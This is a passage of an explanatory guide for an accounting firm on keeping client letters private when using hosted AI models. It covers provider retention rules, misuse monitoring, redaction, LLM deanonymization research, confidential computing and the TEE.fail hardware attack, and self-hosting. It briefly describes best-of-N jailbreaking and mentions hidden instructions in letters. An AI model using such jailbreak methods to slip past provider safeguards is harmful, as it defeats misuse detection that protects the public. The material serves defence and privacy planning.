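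The firm can guard against both mistakes by having its own gateway hold the only access keys, all from projects with zero data retention, and reject calls to any function the firm hasn't approved. After each change to the software, a tester can send an invented letter and try to fetch the saved response. If OpenAI returns it, zero data retention isn't working on that route. Even if the fetch fails, a copy could still exist somewhere the firm can't see.

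Anthropic's zero-retention agreements have similar gaps. They don't cover beta products or Claude for Work unless the customer negotiates that coverage, and Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them. Structured outputs, which make a response follow a fixed format, leave cached data with Anthropic for up to 24 hours. The firm might well use structured outputs in its redesigned email assistant, where a model fills in a form from each letter.

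### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* had noted in April that staff had finished an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards.

From 9 June, Anthropic required prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Customers with zero data retention had to turn retention on for any workspace where they wanted to use them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flags possible harm, and a log they can't alter records each access. When customers use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud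 services, the data stays with the cloud company.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each may look like an odd but harmless question. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a similar example from Aleah Houze of OpenAI, in which someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

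Keeping data can also protect the customer. If a thief stole the firm's access key and used it to plan break-ins, a provider with a month of records might notice questions about network intrusions coming from an account previously used only to summarise tax letters. The firm could check its own logs in the same way, but a provider can't rely on customers to do this, since many wouldn't and some may be the attackers.

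Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers still objected, because adding another company that holds client data meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers or other restricted information, so they wanted their own trained staff to review anything suspicious. The accounting firm would have the same difficulty with papers from a client's lawyer.

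*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that the retention rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

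### Moving the records to the customer

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents it as a way to keep offering zero data retention as models become more capable. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored records into the customer's own cloud account. The company also offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready.

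OpenAI began rolling out its system in September, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Its documentation now includes setup requirements for customers and refers to a technical white paper that the company had planned to publish that month. Anthropic opened its system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the beta works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come.

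| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content stays | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's in a separate option | The customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the content | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's monitoring software, which the cloud company operates on some platforms |
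| What the provider receives | The category and severity of an alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A "Safety Case" with the type of harm, its status and the IDs of flagged transcripts |

Both systems still depend on someone keeping a history of requests. Bloomberg's Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep prompts and responses from Anthropic's strongest models for 30 days. "Zero data retention" here means that Anthropic keeps no lasting copy, while the customer pays a cloud company to store one.

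The monitoring software also has to decrypt the records to read them. The DeepLearning.AI analysis, written while both systems were still previews, points out that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it". It found that neither company had explained how the software would read the data or published an independent audit. Someone who controls the software could change what it sends back, unless protected hardware prevents this. In the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges.

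The firm should also ask who holds the encryption keys for OpenAI's own storage option. In August, OpenAI wrote that customers would control the keys and that its staff would have no copy. Its documentation now describes an option called Private Retention, which keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. Staff may not review that content "unless required by applicable law", but it is unclear how they could review it at all without the keys.

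Anthropic's customers may have trouble investigating an alert. The customer's security team is supposed to review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. But a Safety Case doesn't contain the conversation, and Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's staff can't directly read the stored records, which can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning. The customer would probably have to match the transcript IDs to its own log of requests, which would then need the same protection as its client files.

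The customer also now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank has a security team for this, but an accounting firm may have one part-time administrator. On Anthropic's own platform, the system covers only requests made through the Messages function. It does not cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions with hosted agents, so adding one of these features can again leave a letter stored with the provider.

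The temporary option avoids the stored history but is a weak basis for a long-term promise to clients. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows Anthropic to change or withdraw it and limits it to eligible customers' own internal business applications, so the firm might no longer qualify if it later opened its assistant to clients. By late November the option also covered Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had added to its list of restricted models on 9 November.

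### What stored letters are exposed to

Suppose the firm sends *λ* letters a day and the provider keeps each for *T* days. At any time the provider then holds

*N* = *λT*

At 200 letters a day and 30 days' retention, the store holds *N* = 6,000 letters. An intruder who copied it once would get all of them. An intruder who stayed another 10 days could also take the 2,000 letters that arrived in that time, for a total of 8,000. With no stored copies, an intruder who could read live requests would still get those 2,000. Zero data retention therefore protects letters sent before a break-in, but not letters sent during it.

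**Court orders.** A court can extend the retention period *T* without the firm's consent. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had erased. The order also covered API customers who did not have zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations.

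The preservation duty lasted about 136 days. At 200 letters a day, an accounting firm on the default terms could have had about 33,000 requests in the preserved logs, including the 6,000 already there when the order began. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no copy to preserve.

Keeping the records in the firm's own cloud account may not give the same protection. The DeepLearning.AI analysis notes that neither company has said whether a plaintiff suing the provider could reach logs on a customer's servers. If the firm itself is sued, a court could order it to preserve the records and might order it to produce them. The firm should ask its lawyer about this before turning on either monitoring system.

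**Breaches at suppliers.** In November 2025 an intruder broke into the systems of Mixpanel, a web analytics company that OpenAI used, and exported data about some of OpenAI's API customers, including names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said the breach exposed no prompts, responses, passwords or access keys.

Zero data retention would not have prevented this breach, because it covers the content of requests, not a customer's account details. A criminal who knows the administrator's name, employer and account ID can write a convincing email asking for the firm's access key. The firm should ask the provider for a list of every supplier that receives the firm's data, including account data, and a deadline for reporting a breach at any of them.

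A log of who opened a conversation helps to identify an employee who misused their access, and may deter others, but it doesn't prevent the first misuse. Anthropic automatically deletes data after 30 days, with exceptions for flagged data and legal duties. Under its general policy, it can keep flagged content for up to two years. A letter about a client's alleged fraud could be kept far longer than the firm expects if a classifier mislabels it as an attempt to commit fraud.

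The firm can encrypt some stored data with keys it manages, which OpenAI supports for application state. This helps if someone steals the storage, but OpenAI's systems still need to decrypt the data to use it. The firm's administrators are insiders too, and anyone who controls both the keys and the cloud account has more power than most of the provider's staff, so two different people should hold these roles.

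### What data residency covers

With data residency, OpenAI promises to store customer content in the region the customer chooses, if a function needs to store it. This doesn't shorten the retention period or change who can read the data.

Choosing a region does not always control where the model runs. OpenAI offers storage and processing in the United States, in Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland) and, for a few models, in the United Arab Emirates. In its other regions, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, OpenAI promises only storage. A British firm that chooses the UK region could therefore have letters processed, and temporarily stored, in another country.

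A US firm also has to choose a region if its tax rules restrict sending client information abroad, because OpenAI's global setting does not limit where data is processed. The firm can create a US project or send individual requests to OpenAI's US address. To use a region outside the United States, it needs approval for stricter retention controls and a contract amendment. Models released since 5 March 2026 cost 10% more with data residency.

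Data residency covers only customer content. Other data may leave the chosen region, including account details, usage statistics, billing information, support requests, and the field names and descriptions in forms that the model fills in. The firm should therefore keep client names out of form definitions and support tickets. Residency also doesn't cover data that the assistant sends to an outside tool.

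Storing data in the client's own country doesn't keep it away from foreign courts, though a provider can't hand over data it has no copy of. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with the right legal order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Frankfurt.

### Choosing terms for the firm

OpenAI decides who gets zero data retention, and it may refuse a firm that spends $30,000 a year. In that case the firm can switch off response storage and use only functions that save nothing by default, but prompts may still stay in the abuse logs for 30 days or more. A partner has to decide whether the clients' contracts and the rules on their data allow prompts to be kept in those logs.

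Summarising tax letters probably doesn't require the strongest model. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies only to the models on its list, and eligible customers can use its other models with zero data retention. The firm could use one of those other models for letters and keep the listed models for work without client data, in a separate workspace with its own access key.

The contract should name each function the firm uses and set a maximum retention period for every copy of the data, including caches, backups and flagged requests. It should require the provider to give notice before withdrawing zero data retention from a model, early enough for the firm to switch to another. It should also require the provider to tell the firm about any court order that covers the firm's data, unless the law forbids it, so that the firm can object before the provider hands over client data.

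## Choosing between redaction, protected hardware and your own machines

The firm can't check most of what a provider promises about storage and access. It can depend less on these promises if it removes identifying details from letters, uses hardware designed to keep the operator out, has the provider compute on encrypted letters, or runs a model itself. Each option still requires trust in something, such as a redaction program, a chip maker or the firm's own administrator.

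### Redacting letters before they leave

Redaction software replaces identifying details before a letter goes to the model. The firm could follow the method that Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, describe:

1. The software takes the client's name from the firm's records and finds every mention of it, including the first name or surname alone.
2. Fixed patterns find details with a regular format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and US social security numbers.
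3. A small language-processing model finds other people's names, such as a business partner's.
4. The software replaces each detail with a numbered placeholder, such as "PERSON_1", and reuses it whenever the same detail reappears. The model can then still tell people apart.
5. When the summary comes back, the software restores the real details from a list that never leaves the firm.

On 100 invented CVs, searching for the known name and fixed patterns caught 88.9% of the details but missed every referee's name. Adding the third step raised this to 100%. The fastest version took about 13 milliseconds, compared with nine seconds for a typical model response. But the CVs all followed one template and used only five referees' names, so real letters will be harder to redact.

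In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested tools on 100 real notes from a children's cancer service. The table shows what share of 5,322 known identifiers each tool removed (recall) and what share of its redactions were correct (precision).

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% |
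| Stanford TiDE, without the patient list it normally uses | 75.9% | About 80% |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% |

Even the language models missed local shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. When the researchers named four kinds of local identifier in the instructions, Sonnet's misses of this sort fell from 61 to 13. The accounting firm should list its own client codes and office names in the same way. The models also removed 414 apparent identifiers that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and found all were genuine, so a tool's measured recall can be wrong when annotators miss identifiers.

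Using a hosted model for redaction would send the provider the details the firm wants to hide, so the firm would need to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V3.2.

Detection rates also vary with the type of data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. For the most sensitive details, including health, religion and criminal offences, recall was 7% for Microsoft's widely used Presidio, 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Sonnet 4.6. Documents full of figures cause detectors to redact too much. In the maths lessons in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), more than 90% of the items one system redacted as phone numbers or driving licences were neither. The same mistake on a tax letter could delete the income figure.

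Small error rates add up over many files. If each of 12,000 files contains ten identifiers and a redaction tool has recall *r*, it leaves 120,000 × (1 − *r*) identifiers exposed. If the misses are independent, the share of files with at least one exposed identifier is 1 − *r*¹⁰.

| Recall | Identifiers exposed | Files with at least one exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24,000 | About 10,700 |
| 96% | 4,800 | About 4,000 |
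| 99% | 1,200 | About 1,150 |
| 99.9% | 120 | About 120 |

A redaction tool that misses an unusual name once will probably miss it throughout the file, so the exposed identifiers would be concentrated in fewer files.

Redaction can also make answers worse. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model compared 50 pairs of answers, one to a prompt containing personal details and the other to its redacted version. It rated the answer to the original prompt better in 78% of the pairs. The models were small, but a different judge gave similar results on 20 pairs.

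The firm can also replace real details with believable false ones and restore the originals in the response. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that no known personal detail reached the model in its own test of 1,124 queries. But a false birth date could make a model calculate the wrong pension age, so the firm should not replace any detail that affects the tax answer.

### Recognising a client without a name

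Suppose a letter concerns the only vet on a small island, who sold the practice in 2024 after a divorce. Anyone on the island could identify the client, and a model with web search might too.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote synthetic interviews based on public information about 822 real people, removed the names, and asked models to identify the people. The five best set-ups each identified the right person 47% to 48% of the time. For six set-ups with web search, 89% to 97% of the answers the model marked as high-confidence were correct. An attacker could therefore keep only the high-confidence answers and trust most of them.

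They then used Presidio to mask names, places and similar details in 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person. The average success rate across 12 set-ups fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters because most of the clues were ordinary words, such as a description of someone's job next to a project and a date. Removing the passages that a model had learned to recognise as identifying reduced the average success rate to 35%.

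These people had all described themselves publicly on Reddit, so they were easier to find than most of the firm's clients. Wen and Li found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks among 1,250 real anonymised interviews published by Anthropic, but had no list of true identities to confirm them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) also identified some of these interviewees, as well as pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News.

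The firm should therefore treat a redacted letter as client data, with the same permissions and retention limits as the original. Redaction still makes it harder for someone with stolen logs to search for a client's name or tax number.

### How confidential computing works

A provider's server normally decrypts a letter where the server's operator could read it. Confidential computing instead processes the letter inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the operator's software.

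Google's Private AI Compute uses this approach for AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone's request is bound for a server with an AMD processor, which encrypts the memory of each virtual machine separately. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), neither the server's operating system nor the software that manages its virtual machines can decrypt that memory.
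2. Before the phone connects, the server has to prove what it is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. This is remote attestation.
3. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches approved software, the two sides set up keys for an encrypted connection. If either check fails, the phone doesn't send the request.
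4. The protected servers check one another in the same way before passing the request on to the machine that runs the model. Google allows only attested software on these machines and gives administrators no way into it.

A business can use the same checks to control access to stored files. It encrypts the files, and its key server releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation.

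Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the service, and the review took 100 person-days (NCC Group, 2025). The reviewers found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' network addresses. The leak could be used to identify users under certain conditions, but Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes the timing hard to interpret (The Hacker News, 2025).

Private AI Compute serves phone features, so the firm can't use it for tax letters. The firm would have to find a provider that runs its models on protected hardware, or rent such hardware and run an open-weight model on it. OpenAI is studying the approach, but Tetali describes it as "an open area of exploration".

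The firm would still have to trust the chip maker and whoever physically holds the machine, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains. Attestation proves only which software the machine loaded. If the approved software copies every letter into a log, it will pass attestation and still leak them, so someone independent has to inspect the code. Google's AI chips require more trust in one company, because Google both designs them and runs the data centres.

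Protected hardware can slow models only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with protection on and off on Nvidia's B200 graphics processors (GPUs). Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their speed, while those running standard software lost 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a good result, but they report that Nvidia found similarly small slowdowns.

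Most of the avoidable delay comes from sending commands to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In one test, a model needed about 181 commands for each step of its output, and each step took 2.4 times as long with protection. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single batch reduced the slowdown to 4%.

### Physical attacks on protected machines

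In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on protected machines with recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker puts a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, then records the encrypted data passing through. The attacker must also control the core of the operating system. Schneier (2025) says in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

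The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. An attacker can record how known values look when encrypted, then recognise those values when secret calculations use them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for under $1,000 and extracted a key that Intel machines use for attestation, which let them sign false attestations for any machine. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own while running AI software with no protection.

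Two similar attacks from earlier that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same physical memory location and uses the overlap to extract secrets.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD takes the same view, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

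A guarded data centre makes it hard to tamper with the server that holds the firm's letters. But an attacker could extract a key from a machine at home and use it to make an unprotected server look genuine. The attacker would still have to get the firm's software to connect to that server, perhaps through a hostile gateway. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying a machine's location or accepting only processors on a list of those kept in secure places. With those checks, confidential computing protects well against other customers and remote administrators, but the firm must still trust the company that controls the building.

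### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data that it can't decrypt. The firm would encrypt a letter, the provider would run the model on the encrypted numbers, and only the firm could decrypt the result.

The encryption scheme most researchers use for language models supports addition and multiplication, so they must approximate the model's other functions with these operations. Each multiplication uses up part of the encrypted data's capacity for further calculation. A slow step called bootstrapping restores that capacity, and a model needs it many times.

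Processing an encrypted prompt has become much faster. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reported that a model with 8 billion weights took 366 seconds to process 128 tokens, or about 100 words, on one Nvidia H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, for the same model and prompt length.

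Writing a response takes far longer. *ROSETTA* (2026) estimates 5.2 to 6.8 minutes for each new token on one A100, an older GPU. At the faster rate, a 150-token summary would take about 13 hours. A firm summarizing 200 letters a day would need about 108 of these GPUs running constantly, plus more to read the letters.

Encrypted classification is closer to practical use. BERT-Base, a small model often used for sorting text, ran under encryption in 15 seconds on one H100 (You et al.). But without encryption, BERT-Base runs on an ordinary office computer, so the firm wouldn't need to send its cases elsewhere. Encrypted computing makes more sense when another company owns a small model and won't let anyone download it.

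The firm would no longer have to trust the provider to keep the letter secret, as long as the encryption is sound and the firm protects its key. But Fan and colleagues assume the server follows the agreed procedure. A dishonest provider could return a wrong answer, and even an honest one can see how long the prompt is.

### Running a model on your own machines

According to Tom's Hardware, the aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on its own air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks. Nvidia uses an in-house system for work it considers too sensitive for Anthropic's Fable. Microsoft offers a middle option: isolated cloud servers that send nothing to outside AI companies. This is expensive, and the customer still has to trust Microsoft.

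The best open-weight models do as well as closed ones on some tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were among the five most accurate set-ups in Wen and Li's identification test. On the hospital notes, DeepSeek V3.2 found more identifiers than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made more than three times as many wrong redactions. Neither task is much like summarising a tax letter, so the firm should have an open model and a hosted one summarise the same test letters, and have accountants compare the summaries without knowing which model wrote each one.

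The size of the model largely determines the hardware. The memory needed for the weights, in gigabytes, is

billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 120 billion weights needs 60 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single 96-gigabyte GPU. Kimi K2.5, with 1.1 trillion weights, needs 550 gigabytes, or at least six such GPUs. Both need additional memory for the prompts.

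For a small firm, staff may cost more than hardware. Suppose a server for the smaller model costs $20,000 and lasts four years, and a quarter of an administrator's time costs $30,000 a year. The firm would spend $35,000 a year before paying for electricity or a spare server, compared with the $30,000 it pays its provider. A firm that already employs a capable administrator, or has many more letters, could save money by running its own server.

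The firm also takes over the provider's security work. It has to install updates, control accounts, protect backups, watch the logs and check each downloaded model for malware and backdoors. A part-time administrator might not notice an intruder whom a large provider's security team would catch. Hidden instructions in a letter can still mislead a model that runs in-house.

A model on the firm's own machines changes only when the firm replaces it, so the firm's test results stay valid for longer. An air gap would also enforce the rule that the assistant reading client files has no way to send data out. The software that sends email would then have to run on another machine.

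### A route for each of the firm's projects

None of the three projects requires confidential computing. But if two providers offer similar models and retention terms, the firm should prefer one that uses protected hardware and lets customers check the attestation.

| Use | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Letter summaries | A hosted model with zero data retention, after the firm's software replaces names, addresses and tax numbers | Each request exposes only one letter, and an accountant can compare the summary with the original. Redaction limits the harm if the provider keeps a copy. |
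| File search and email assistant | Files and search index on the firm's own machines, with an open-weight model there if it passes the firm's tests and the firm can maintain the server. Otherwise, a hosted model with zero data retention receives only the passages it needs. | Whole client files contain too many clues for redaction to hide. Keeping the index in-house means that no outside company holds all 12,000 files. |
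| Case classifier | A small open-weight model, trained and run on the firm's own machines | Sorting cases doesn't need a large model. The past cases and the weights trained on them never leave the firm. |
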